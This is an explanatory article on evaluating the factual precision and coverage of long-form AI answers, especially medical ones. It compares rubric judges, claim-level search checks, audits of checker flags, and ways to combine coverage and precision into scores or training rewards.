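The judge distinguishes between content that is missing and content that the response contradicts. Let *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* be the numbers of checks that a response meets, partially meets, misses and contradicts. The score for each level is

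$$\frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

Suppose the four trial criteria had equal weight and the one on dizziness included the 6% figure. Answer U would meet three and contradict one, for a score of (3 − 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.20. Answer P would meet three and miss one, for a score of 0.75. Ordinary coverage would give both answers 0.75.

This also affects rankings of real models. Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of GAMUT's checks and GPT-4o met 29.7%, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher overall, 34.2% against 33.0%. Qwen contradicted 8.7% of the checks, while GPT-4o contradicted 3.4%.

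Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, at 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Its score rose to 73.7% when the question named the subject of the picture, so part of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise the subject. Much of the expected content was still missing when the subject was named.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by omission, but GAMUT counts a contradiction only if it concerns a listed fact, so false claims about anything else don't lower the score. Answer U would score 1.00 if its percentage were corrected, even with the stroke claim left in. GAMUT is good evidence that models leave out a lot, but it doesn't show how often they add false claims.

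### Checking the errors that the rubric missed

Farrow and colleagues tested a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers, each with a sound and a flawed version that the rubric had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each claim and decided whether the results supported it. GPT-4.1 had also graded the answers with the rubric, so the test changed the procedure but kept the same judge.

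A planted error escapes this check if the splitter fails to isolate it as a claim or if the judge accepts the claim. The last column multiplies the splitter's success rate by the judge's.

| Error type | Isolated as a claim | Flagged, if isolated | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dosage error | 88.9% | 93.8% | 83% |
| Threshold error | 83.3% | 73.3% | 61% |
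| Over-triage | 63.9% | 87.0% | 56% |
| **All 11 types tested** | **88.7%** | **87.5%** | **78%** |

The check did best on invented evidence, which the rubric had detected least. Searching should also help with genuine recent studies, since GPT-4.1 called 29 of 30 fictional when it judged from memory. Farrow and colleagues did not repeat that test with searches, however. They excluded omissions because a deleted instruction leaves no claim for the check to verify.

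The check's weakness is that it also flags sound answers. The paper's main text reports that the judge flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. If this means at least one flag per response, a rate of only 2.5% per claim would produce it, assuming 32 claims per response and independent flags. But the caption of the detailed results describes the 55.3% as the share flagged when the judge checked the original wording of the altered passage. In that case, the judge flagged more than half of those passages before they contained a planted error, and a flag would be much weaker evidence of an error.

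Some of these flags may also be correct, since nobody had verified the original answers. Farrow and colleagues call the work a prototype. It shows that searching can find errors a rubric misses, but it does not yet show that the flags are reliable enough to score an answer automatically.

Even with perfect flagging, a single error barely lowers the precision of a long answer. One dangerous dose among 32 claims lowers it by about 3 percentage points, the same as one trivial mistake. For medical answers, the list of flagged claims is therefore more useful than the percentage.

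### How many flags are right

Someone has to read the flagged claims to find out how often a flag is right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* for all 606 claims that their checker rejected. GPT-5.4 had answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and the checker, GPT-4.1 mini, had compared each claim with passages from European guidelines.

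| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true error | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that followed a different source | 50 | 8% |
| A claim that fitted another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the flags were true errors, so counting every flag would have roughly doubled the apparent number of detected errors. Repeated runs also flagged different claims, so a single run found 36–41% of the known errors, while three runs together found 71–80%. A doctor's blind review of 100 claims that the checker had accepted suggested that about 3% of accepted claims were wrong.

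The checker was a small model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. But the audit is a good reason to have a person read the flagged claims before they affect a score, which is far less work than reading every answer in full. Automatic correction is riskier, because the system's rewrites of flagged claims introduced 35% of the true errors that remained in the final answers.

A trial summary is easier to check because the checker needs only the trial report. It therefore cannot retrieve the wrong passage or an outdated guideline, though it can still misread the report.

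### Ways to combine support with coverage

Once a grader has both measures, it can report them separately or combine them. The choice decides whether U or P comes first.

| Method | Answer F | Answer U | Answer P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and precision reported separately | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.67 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mean that favours coverage (F2) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
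| Coverage, but 0 if precision is below 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The lower of coverage and precision | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Separate numbers preserve the most information. They let a doctor see that U is complete but unreliable and that P is reliable but incomplete. But they don't produce a ranking, and a training algorithm needs a single reward.

The harmonic mean is the usual compromise, but it is only one of a family of means. F2 gives coverage more influence than precision:

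$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

F2 puts U back in first place, ahead of P. Using a mean therefore still requires a judgement about how bad a false claim is compared with an omission, but that judgement is built into the formula, where readers may not notice it.

F2 can still suit some purposes. *Thomson* (2026) describes one example, a grading method called DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-based Evaluation). To measure precision, DeCE extracts the factual elements of a response and compares each with the full reference answer. To measure recall, it takes criteria from only part of the reference answer, so a response can include the rest but doesn't have to. Its F2 score correlated at 0.78 with the judgements of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a model that gave each response a single score.

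That strongly supports separating the two measures in law, where the experts apparently cared a lot about completeness, but it doesn't show that F2 is right for medical advice. DeCE also needs a reference answer, and it can penalize a response for a true statement that isn't in that answer.

SAFE's creators proposed another mean, F1@K, for questions with no list of expected facts. If a response contains *S* supported facts and readers want about *K*, its recall is

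$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. The measure thus penalises short answers, but its recall counts supported facts without checking for particular ones. Suppose *K* is 3 and a summary of the trial says only that 240 adults took part, that some received a placebo and that the researchers measured blood pressure. All three claims are true, so the summary's F1@3 is 1.00, yet it meets none of the four criteria in the trial rubric.

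When someone can name what an answer should cover, an evaluator can check coverage directly instead of relying on a count of claims. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues verify each claim and match the claims to the aspects of the topic that the text should cover.

A minimum standard of support prevents an answer from compensating for false claims with more coverage. Jiang and colleagues recommend something similar for clinical safety, a cap on the score that points from other criteria cannot offset. The standard is hard to set. If at least 90% of claims must have support, a summary with six claims fails after one unsupported claim, while an answer with 32 claims can contain three and still pass. Wrongly flagging a single claim can also turn a good score into a zero. A rule against any dangerous claim makes more sense than a percentage, provided that a person confirms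 each one.

*MetaRubric* applies a less strict limit to the training reward. Besides grading each criterion, the judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole. The reward cannot exceed this support rating, and a separate factor can reduce the reward by up to half if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. If U's support rating equalled its claim precision, its reward could be at most 0.67, below P's 0.80.

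Because the reward is the lower of coverage and the support rating, a false addition can lower it even when every criterion is met. But a response with coverage of 0.60 gets the same reward whether its support rating is 0.70 or 1.00, so the reward does little to discourage false claims when coverage is low.

Models trained with *MetaRubric* were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, than models trained with an ordinary rubric judge. On HealthBench Hard, the gain was about 2 to 3 points. The method also changes the criteria, their weights and the training prompts, so these results don't show how much the limit on unsupported claims contributed.

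### The dispute over harmless additions

All of these methods depend on what counts as unsupported. Some graders count any outside fact as an error, even a true one such as the link between high blood pressure and strokes, while others count only outside facts that could mislead the reader.

The strict rule can produce odd rankings. Answer F makes five claims, all supported. If it added two true background sentences, its precision under the strict rule would fall to 5/7 and its F1 to 0.83. It would then rank below P, which leaves out the length of the trial. Under the lenient rule, F would keep its perfect score.

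In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how far strict checks can depart from human judgement. They used 160 responses based on supplied texts, and human annotators had judged half of the responses faithful. One judge either gave a free-form verdict or applied a list of generic faithfulness checks, all of which a response had to pass.

| Method | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
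|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Using ten checks instead of three led to many more faithful responses being rejected but caught hardly any more unfaithful ones. One check forbade conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, and that check alone rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions. Those answers combined information from several passages, which requires some inference, and the annotators had accepted that inference.

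Requiring a response to pass every check made this worse. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten.

The strict rule is still right for some tasks. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* tests whether models use only the claims a user supplies, and even the best models failed to do so in over 70% of their texts. If a company asks for a product description based only on approved statements, any added claim is a failure, even if it is true.

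Santillana uses separate labels for contradicted and unverifiable claims, which settles part of the dispute. The trial report contradicts U's "under 1%", so both sides would count it as an error. But the report doesn't mention strokes, so the false claim that the drug prevents them and the true claim that high blood pressure makes them more likely are both labeled unverifiable. To tell these apart, the grader has to check outside the report whether each claim is true, and consider whether a reader might act on it.
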